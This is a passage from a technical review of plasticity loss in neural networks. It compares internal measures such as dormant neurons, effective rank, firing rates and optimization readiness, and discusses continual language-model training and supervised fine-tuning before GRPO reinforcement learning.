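Rescaling also changes the dormancy score. Suppose the rescaled quarter of a layer had the same average activation as the rest. With $\gamma = 1/8$, a neuron that started at 0.6 times the layer's average would drop to about 0.096 times the new average and count as dormant at a threshold of 0.1. Yet it would respond to the same inputs as before, and neither the network's predictions nor the number of dead neurons would change.

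### Ranking checkpoints by how well they will learn

The strongest tests so far of whether internal signs predict the ability to learn come from supervised learning, where researchers can give every checkpoint the same new task. Wang and colleagues first proved that a high rank does not guarantee learning. They built a network that cannot learn certain labels, yet with 100 inputs its features have an entropy-based effective rank of 98, and its empirical neural tangent kernel also has a rank of 98.

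The researchers built that network by hand, so they also tested ordinary ones. One set of networks learned a slowly changing regression problem, and another learned to recognize handwritten digits whose pixels were rearranged for each task. The researchers saved a checkpoint every five tasks, trained each one on held-out tasks and recorded the fraction of the starting loss that this training removed. For pairs of checkpoints from the same run, they then tested whether each measure could be used to pick the one that learned more, which random guessing would do half the time.

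The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly after one or 100 training steps.

| Measure | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Digits, 1 step | Digits, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98.7 | 97.7 | 90.6 | 89.9 |
| Entropy-based effective rank of features | 69.8 | 70.4 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| PCA rank of features (99%) | 68.9 | 69.4 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| Rank of the neural tangent kernel | 76.5 | 77.9 | – | – |
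| Rank of the Hessian | 73.4 | 74.6 | 82.1 | 71.7 |
| Share of neurons not dormant | 67.1 | 67.9 | 34.6 | 39.1 |

Feature rank predicted learning fairly well on the digits and only modestly on the regression problem. The share of neurons that were not dormant did worse than guessing on the digits. At face value, networks with more active neurons tended to learn less, but ties may explain part of this result. The scoring rule counts a tie in the measure as an error, which penalizes coarse measures. The regression networks, for example, had only ten hidden neurons, so the share could take just 11 values. With 201 checkpoints per run, at least 8% of the pairs must have tied.

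Optimization readiness is the measure that Wang and colleagues propose:

$$\text{OR}=\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{L}\times\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2+V}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the new task, $g$ is its average gradient, and $V$ is the variance of the gradient across minibatches. The first factor is high when the gradient is large relative to the loss, and the second is high when gradients from different minibatches point in similar directions. With $\lVert g\rVert^2=4$, $L=2$ and $V=12$, the factors are 2 and 0.25, so the readiness is 0.5.

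The measure's success is less surprising than it looks in the table, because for a small step the fall in the loss is roughly the learning rate times the squared gradient, so the measure nearly computes the one-step result it is meant to predict. When Wang and colleagues tested the digit networks on pictures of clothing, the squared gradient alone ranked 96.5% of pairs correctly, against 97.1% for the full measure and 88.9% for effective rank. The high accuracy after 100 steps is more impressive, but computing the measure still requires the labels of the new task. An agent's future targets are unknown, so the measure would work more like a very short probe than a sign that can be read from the network alone.

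The networks also learned the held-out tasks better after some training than near their random starting weights, and their ability to learn declined only later. Wang and colleagues suggest that earlier tasks at first helped the networks learn similar ones. A sign that only measures distance from the starting state would wrongly indicate a decline during that early period.

Other studies also provide counterexamples. Lewandowski and others built experiments in which update size, dormancy, feature rank and weight norm could each be a misleading sign of a network's ability to learn. Baveja and others showed in 2025 that Hessian rank, gradient norm and the entropy of neurons' signs could not fully account for trainability on their own.

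### Predicting accuracy on later tasks

A good sign should also predict performance when nobody knows the next task. Cheng (2026), in *Local Redundancy*, proposed a measure of how much information about random labels a network could take in with one very small training step. The exact quantity is too hard to compute, but Cheng proved a lower bound for a step of size $\epsilon$:

$$R(\theta_0,\epsilon)\ \ge\ \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_{\theta_0}}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0;x,y)\rVert^2\big]+O(\epsilon^2)$$

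$R$ is the local redundancy of a network with weights $\theta_0$, $L$ is its loss, $x$ are artificial inputs and $y$ are labels drawn at random from the network's own predicted probabilities. For the inputs, Cheng generated 5,000 images of coloured rectangles and circles that the network never trained on, then measured the average squared gradient.

Cheng trained an image classifier with about 5.5 million weights on a series of 3,000 tasks, each requiring it to tell apart two kinds of ImageNet object. After each task, Cheng recorded several measures to compare with the network's average accuracy on the next ten tasks. Because accuracy drifted down over the series, Cheng removed the part that the task number alone could predict before comparing them.

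| Measure | Correlation with later accuracy |
|---|---|
| Local redundancy | 0.089 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 0.073 |
| Weight norm | 0.046 |
| Dormant ratio | 0.034 |
| Gradient norm on the training data | 0.016 |

Local redundancy ranked first, but its correlation of 0.089 accounts for less than 1% of the remaining variation. Some of that variation was unpredictable, because the next ten tasks might happen to be easy or hard. Controlling for the task number also removes most of the long decline that plasticity loss would cause. The low correlations therefore show only that the measures added little information beyond the task number, not that they missed the decline.

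The correlations also have odd signs. Read literally, they mean that, once the trend was removed, networks with larger weights and more dormant neurons did slightly better later. The paper's introduction also rates local redundancy above effective rank, but effective rank is not one of the four measures compared in this experiment.

In a second experiment, Cheng used the measures to choose between checkpoints. A network learned to forecast readings from one electricity transformer station, and a checkpoint from that training then learned to forecast readings from another. Over 120 runs, the checkpoints with the highest local redundancy reached an average error of 0.1937 on the second station. Choosing by the lowest validation loss gave 0.1952, the fewest dormant neurons 0.1960 and the smallest weights 0.1968. The two familiar signs, dormant neurons and weight size, were therefore slightly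 worse guides than validation loss. Testing learning directly, by briefly training a new final layer on data from the second station, gave the best choice, with an error of 0.1918. Cheng notes that these results show prediction, not causation.

### Whether one checkpoint is enough

Measuring a sign only once might miss information about how a network reached its current state. A low rank, for example, can mean that a network has barely begun to learn or that training has damaged it. Hofmann and Mäder tested whether a record of past training improves predictions of later learning.

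The researchers trained small networks on 12 tasks and then on a thirteenth that was the same for every network. In one group, the 12 tasks cycled through three patterns. In the second, every task was new, and in the third, successive tasks conflicted. At four points, the researchers trained a copy of each network on another task for 100 updates and measured how fast its loss fell. One model predicted this speed from 748 measurements of the current checkpoint, including ranks, weight norms, gradients and activations. Other models also used a summary of the training history.

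The history did not help. The main history model's error was 21.4% higher than the error of the model without history (90% interval from 8.1% lower to 91.9% higher), while the researchers had required it to be at least 10% lower. But the test used only six training histories, and they estimate that reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take between 195 and 276 histories.

The model without history also did badly. Its test error was 1.33, on a scale where the responses used to fit it had a standard deviation of 1. If the test responses had the same average and spread, always guessing the average would have given an error of about 1. The test responses may have varied more, because they came from new tasks. The model's error was also lower, at 0.64, on the networks used to select the models. Still, hundreds of internal measurements together did not predict learning reliably in this test.

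History was more useful for predicting how a whole run would end. In a separate set of 1,560 supervised runs of up to 240 passes over the data, the same kind of model predicted the final error 30.3% more accurately after 12 passes than the current validation error did. After 48 passes, the two were about equally accurate. After seeing the results, Hofmann and Mäder suggested that history helps only while the current state is a poor predictor of the outcome.

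### Firing rates compared with rank and weight size

Another test of the signs is whether they distinguish training methods that preserve plasticity from those that do not. *Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) applies this test to a neuron's firing rate, the fraction of inputs for which its weighted sum is positive. A rate near 0% indicates a dead ReLU neuron, and one near 100% indicates a linearized neuron, which the dormant ratio would miss. The paper examines the distribution of rates across all neurons, because a network with half its neurons dead and half linearized would average about 50% and could look healthy.

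Most of the experiments used image classifiers. On a series of ImageNet tasks, effective rank separated the methods well. Ordinary training ended with a rank of about 92, while methods that combined weight decay with batch normalization, which standardizes each neuron's sums across a minibatch, ended between 257 and 333. On a growing set of CIFAR-100 classes, effective rank did not order the methods reliably, because six of the seven gaps between neighbouring methods were smaller than the standard error.

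Weight size was more misleading, because a low weight norm can be a sign of damage. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the methods with the most dormant neurons had the smallest weights, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across eight methods. Robine and colleagues explain that a dormant neuron receives no gradient, so weight decay shrinks its weights unopposed.

Firing rates matched accuracy better in both experiments, though the researchers judged this mainly by comparing plots. There seems to be no single healthy rate. On CIFAR-100, one method kept most neurons' firing rates between 10% and 30% and learned about as well as a network that restarted at each stage. Another method kept them near 50% and did better.

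Robine and colleagues then controlled the firing rates directly by adding an offset to each neuron's weighted sum and adjusting it after every minibatch to hold the rate near 50%. This improved accuracy in both image experiments, even though they already used batch normalization and weight decay. This result is stronger evidence than the comparison of methods because the offset targets the firing rate itself. However, the offset also changes the network's outputs and the gradients that other neurons receive.

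They repeated the intervention with Rainbow agents on six Atari games, with five runs per game. The agents with controlled firing rates scored highest of the four types in four games and tied for the highest score in the other two. In Demon Attack, most neurons in the comparison agents with layer normalization rarely fired, and controlling the rates helped. In BattleZone, layer normalization had already raised the rates, and controlling them further added little. This pattern supports a causal role for firing rates in agents, but the researchers measured game scores, not the ability to fit new targets.

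### A team of agents with few dormant neurons and poor returns

Neuron activity and an agent's return also do not always change together. In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated drones to provide mobile coverage after a disaster. The drones shared one policy network, trained with a multi-agent version of PPO. The task stayed the same in one setting, while in the other the users' movement and needs changed eight times during training.

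The researchers compared ordinary training with two kinds of periodic reset. One reset every neuron with a low activation, and the other reset only those that also had a weak gradient. The table gives average returns, excluding the top and bottom quarters, from only two runs per method.

| Task | Resets | Return | Dormant neurons | Feature rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 83.4 | 40–45% | 9–10 |
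| Fixed | Low activation and weak gradient | 78.4 | 10–18% | About 7 |
| Fixed | Low activation only | 50.6 | 10–18% | – |
| Changing | None | 58.1 | 40–45% | 8–10 |
| Changing | Low activation and weak gradient | 72.6 | 10–20% | 7–8 |
| Changing | Low activation only | 39.4 | 15–30% | 5–6 at the end |

On the fixed task, the agents with the most dormant neurons had the highest returns. Agents given activation-only resets had few dormant neurons, but after about 2.5 million steps their returns dropped abruptly with no rise in dormancy. Qiu and colleagues think the resets had destroyed useful features. The drop shows that a low dormant ratio no longer indicates a healthy network once a method forces the ratio down. It is not evidence that ordinary plasticity loss can occur without raising the dormant ratio, because the agents without resets had no such drop.

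With the more selective method, resetting less often let the dormant share rise from around 20% to 38% but hardly changed returns, which weakens the link further.

Feature rank was also highest in the agents without resets, even on the changing task, where the more selective resets gave better returns. Noisy activity in dormant neurons may have inflated the rank, as Qiu and colleagues suggest, but they did not test this. They counted a neuron as dormant if its activation was below half its layer's average, a much looser threshold than the usual tenth. If average activations followed an exponential distribution, 39% of the neurons in any layer would fall below that threshold. Such neurons could carry useful information, in which case the higher rank would not be due to noise. Removing them and remeasuring the rank and return would help to settle the question.

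The loose threshold also affects the paper's comparison between activations and gradients. In the first layer of the policy network, about 45% of neurons counted as dormant but only 17% had weak gradients. Part of this gap comes from the thresholds, because the cut-off for a weak gradient was 8% of the layer's average, far stricter than the 50% used for activations. Still, resets that ignored gradients led to lower returns in both settings, which supports checking gradients before a reset.

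### Which measures to record

The survey by Klein and colleagues gives reasons to focus on weight norms, the size and spectrum of gradients, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. They propose that large targets lead to a sharper loss through a chain of changes in these quantities. The gradient spectrum shows whether the gradients for different examples point in many directions or only a few. Measuring all of these quantities could show where the chain begins in a particular agent.

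Klein and colleagues are more doubtful about dormancy and rank. They call inactive neurons an obvious and objectively measurable sign, but say it is unclear whether these neurons cause plasticity loss or only result from it. They also cite Gulcehre and colleagues' mixed results on rank.

Those are good reasons not to treat either measure as the cause, but the same doubts apply to the measures in the chain. The weight norm's correlation changed sign in the 128-agent test, and the norm moved in the opposite direction from dormancy in the CIFAR-100 experiment. Klein and colleagues describe a comparison of resets and sharpness-aware minimization in which the agents with the sharper loss earned more reward. The gradient norm depends on how well the network fits its current targets.

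Dormancy and rank also take little compute to measure, since both need only the activations for a sample of inputs, while estimating the largest Hessian eigenvalue takes repeated gradient calculations. Researchers can compute dormancy layer by layer, which helps locate a fault, and a very low rank can reveal redundant features in a network whose neurons are all active. Klein and colleagues accept that a collapse to a very small rank reliably identifies offline agents that fit their data poorly. The *Plasticine* framework lets researchers compare dormancy and the fraction of active units in the same run.

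Recording several signs is most useful alongside a probe task. If a checkpoint learns new targets more slowly than a fresh network, dead neurons in one layer or a single dominant gradient direction suggest what to change next. A high dormant ratio or a large weight norm is not a reason to intervene if the checkpoint learns as fast as the fresh network.

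## Language models and the effect of network size

Most of the networks described so far are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether larger ones avoid plasticity loss. In agents, larger networks have lost less plasticity in some experiments and apparently more in others. Language models can also lose plasticity, but the evidence comes mainly from ordinary text training rather than reinforcement learning.

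### Wider networks on simple tasks

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues repeated their image-labelling experiments with networks of different widths. Wider networks generally lost less of their ability to fit random targets. The measure compares each network with its own starting point, so this result does not just reflect large networks being better at fitting targets. Some loss remained even when the researchers widened a convolutional network to the memory limit of a single graphics processor.

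Lyle and colleagues concluded that plasticity loss is unlikely to limit a large enough network on a simple enough task. Researchers usually can't know in advance whether a task is simple enough.

### Large dense and sparse agents

In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents on the four hardest tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite. The agents used SimBa, a network design with skip connections and layer normalization. Their returns fell once the networks grew beyond about 17 million weights.

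The researchers then randomly removed a share of the weights once, before training. In networks of 109 million weights, removing more of them consistently improved performance, with returns up to 40% higher on tasks such as humanoid walking. In networks of 4.5 million weights, removing many of them reduced performance.

The large dense critics showed several signs of plasticity loss. Their share of dormant neurons rose and their gradients collapsed late in training, while the actors changed little. The large sparse critics had few dormant neurons and kept stronger gradients. Periodic resets greatly improved the large dense agents but did not help the large sparse ones, and sometimes slightly harmed them.

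The response to resets is the best evidence here that the dense networks had lost plasticity, although resets also change how an agent explores. Ma and colleagues did not test the networks on new targets, so their results do not directly contradict the 2023 findings.

Dormant ratios are also hard to compare across widths, because a wider layer can have a higher ratio and still have more active neurons. A layer of 2,048 neurons with 50% dormant has 1,024 active, while a layer of 512 with 10% dormant has about 461. When Ma and colleagues widened the critic of an agent that learns from images, returns gradually improved, yet many neurons were inactive at four times the usual width. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats such measures only as correlates of the ability to learn.

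### Language models that learn one language after another

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* studies language-model training, not reinforcement learning. Its models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. They don't choose actions or train on bootstrapped targets.

The researchers trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding the token embedding layer. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle. They reset the optimizer for every language so that its running averages from earlier languages could not cause the decline.

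They scored each copy by the area under its loss curve on unseen Vietnamese text. A smaller area means faster learning. If the area is 3.00 after the first cycle and 3.03 after a later one, the score has worsened by 1%.

Larger models at first became better at learning Vietnamese because training on the other languages helped. The 314-million-weight model's area shrank by more than 1.5% before it began to grow. Every model eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a fixed mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of language were not necessary for the decline.

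The paper dates the onset of plasticity loss from the point where a model learned Vietnamese best, which is a looser standard than a comparison with a fresh network. The 27-million-weight model passed its best point after about 80 billion tokens but did not fall below its first-cycle score until 320 billion. A model past its best point may still learn Vietnamese faster than a fresh one, and if so, it has not lost plasticity by Klein and colleagues' definition.

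### Model size and onset

The researchers fitted a power law to the onsets:

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

$T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins, and $P$ is the number of weights outside the token layer. Doubling $P$ multiplies the predicted $T$ by about 1.77.

| Weights | Observed onset (blocks) | Onset from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
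| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

The paper concludes that extra size brings diminishing returns, because the estimated exponent is below 1. But the estimate comes from only eight models and has a standard error of 0.10, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.58 to 1.08. That range includes 1, so the onset might grow in proportion to size.

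The learning rate also fell from 0.003 in the smallest model to 0.001 in the largest. Lower learning rates change the weights more slowly, so they may account for some of the delay.

For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts that plasticity loss will begin after 1.8 trillion tokens. The paper compares this with work by Springer and others, who found that models of about that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. The agreement is encouraging, but the prediction is for a model three times as large as any used to fit the formula, and Springer and others did not use a cycle of languages.

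### Signs inside the language models

None of the internal measures consistently tracked the decline. In the 106-million-weight model, the average size of the weights fell between the eighth and twentieth cycles while learning got worse. In the 53-million-weight model, this average rose during the first seven cycles while learning improved.

Dormant neurons accumulated in both of these models, mostly in one layer. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the neurons in the eighth layer were dormant. But dormancy did not rise after the fifth cycle in the 12-million-weight model, which lost the most plasticity of the three models examined closely. These networks also use a smooth alternative to ReLU, so their dormant neurons may still learn.

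The researchers also examined attention heads, the parts of the network that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. Some heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text, while others focused on very few tokens. The share of narrowly focused heads rose in the 53-million-weight model and fell in the 106-million-weight one.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, propose a measure that follows the learning signal instead. A language model's final layer, the readout, has a row of weights for each token. If $W$ is the readout and $g$ is the difference between the correct token and the predicted probabilities, the strength of the signal passed to the earlier layers is

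$$\lVert W^\top g\rVert^2$$

Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the first is correct. Then $g=(0.5,-0.5)$. With readout rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the strength is 0.5. If the second row changes to $(0.9,0.1)$, the strength falls to 0.005, although the error in the probabilities is the same.

Ren and colleagues found that this transmission weakened during long training as the models became worse at learning new tasks. Restoring the readout partly recovered the ability to learn, and helped more where transmission had weakened more. This is better causal evidence than the correlations above. Since the recovery was only partial, the earlier layers must also account for some of the loss.

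### Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Developers often train a language model to copy example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then improve it with reinforcement learning. A common algorithm for the second stage is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and a checker scores them. GRPO then makes answers with above-average scores for the group more likely and the others less likely.

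In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether too much fine-tuning limits later gains from reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on 100,000 mathematics examples for 2 or 32 passes, then trained it using GRPO with eight answers per question. The table gives average scores on eight mathematics, science and general-knowledge tests.

| Passes of fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
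|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |

The over-trained model scored slightly higher at first but lower by the end. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with reinforcement learning producing smaller gains after more passes of fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to lost plasticity, partly because the over-trained model had such low entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in its choice of the next token. Its entropy was 0.024, compared with 0.184 in the moderately trained model. In a choice between two tokens, the over-trained model would pick the less likely one about once in 280 times at that entropy, and the moderately trained model about once in 22.

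They also say that the over-trained model had a sharp loss landscape. Their evidence is that a few weights had moved very far from their original values, which does not measure the landscape's curvature.

During reinforcement learning, the over-trained model had larger gradients, but its weights changed less. The optimizer could have caused this without the weights being rigid. It was a version of Adam, which takes smaller steps when successive gradients point in different directions, even if the gradients are large.

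As a remedy, the researchers averaged the over-trained weights with those of the original model and reset the neurons most responsible for the model's confidence. This lowered the score to 5.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 17.5. The untreated model finished at 14.9. Comparing the final scores is fairer than using the gain of 12.1, which is large because the remedy lowered the starting score. The higher final score shows that the over-trained weights were limiting the model's performance. But the remedy also makes the answers more varied, so the result doesn't show whether the cause was a reduced ability to learn or a lack of exploration.

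### Lost plasticity or too little exploration

Liu and colleagues define plasticity as the ability to improve through later reinforcement learning. The formal definitions are stricter because they compare networks trained on the same inputs and targets, whereas each model in this experiment learned from its own answers. The original model or an earlier checkpoint is a better reference than a network with random weights, which would almost never write a correct answer and earn a reward.

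When a language model gives only a narrow range of answers, reinforcement learning can be slow even if the network can still learn normally. If the correct token has probability $p$, the gradient on its logit in supervised training has size $1-p$. In reinforcement learning, the model must pick the token to earn the reward, so with a reward of 1 the average gradient is $p(1-p)$.

| Probability of the correct token | Supervised gradient | Average reinforcement learning gradient |
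|---|---|---|
| 0.045 | 0.955 | 0.043 |
| 0.0036 | 0.996 | 0.0036 |

The more confident model receives a signal 12 times weaker in reinforcement learning, but a slightly stronger one in supervised training. Its confidence alone would therefore not count as plasticity loss in a supervised test.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, describe a related problem with GRPO. If all $g$ answers in a group are right or all are wrong, none is better than average and the group provides no gradient. When each answer is correct with probability $p$, the chance of such a group is

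$$(1-p)^g+p^g$$

A Qwen coding model fine-tuned for 5.8 passes had a success rate of 0.187 before reinforcement learning and 0.02 after 200 updates. With eight answers per group, the chance that a group provides no gradient is 19% at the first rate and 85% at the second. The real shares may be higher because success varies between problems. If half the problems were impossible and the other half had a success rate of 0.374, the average would still be 0.187, but 51% of groups would provide no gradient.

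More fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's success rate before reinforcement learning but lowered its best result afterwards. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 80.6% of test problems within ten attempts if it had been fine-tuned for one pass, compared with 48.1% if it had been fine-tuned for 5.8 passes. A DeepSeek model that began with success rates of 0.35 to 0.41 did about equally well after any amount of fine-tuning, as expected from the formula.

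The formula explains why a model with a very low success rate stays stuck, but not why the Qwen model's success rate fell. Aphale and Liu also tried to make that model's answers more varied by fine-tuning it to give every token a little probability. It then solved 60% of problems at the first attempt. At that rate, fewer than 2% of groups would lack reward contrast if the problems were equally hard. Yet in its one run of reinforcement learning, it never solved more than 21.4% within ten attempts. A lack of reward contrast is therefore unlikely to have caused the initial failure. Such a large drop also does not suggest that the network was unable to change, though it may have become unstable.

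Other studies give mixed support to the exploration account. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a method that kept entropy higher led to better results after reinforcement learning. But *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) reports that the agent with the second-highest entropy at the end of training solved 22 tasks, while one with lower entropy solved 24.

Reinforcement learning alone can also narrow a model's answers. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* that it raised the share of mathematics problems that models solved at the first attempt, but after about 300 updates the models solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than before reinforcement learning. Training on some problems had made correct answers to others less likely. This resembles forgetting more than plasticity loss, because the researchers measured answers the models could already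 produce, not their ability to learn new ones.

A direct test would be to train copies of the moderately trained and over-trained models on the same recorded answers and rewards, with a new optimizer for each. If the over-trained copy learned as quickly, its narrow range of answers would be the likely cause of its smaller gain. If it learned more slowly, that would be good evidence of plasticity loss. Until someone runs such a test, too little exploration seems the better explanation for at least part of the effect.
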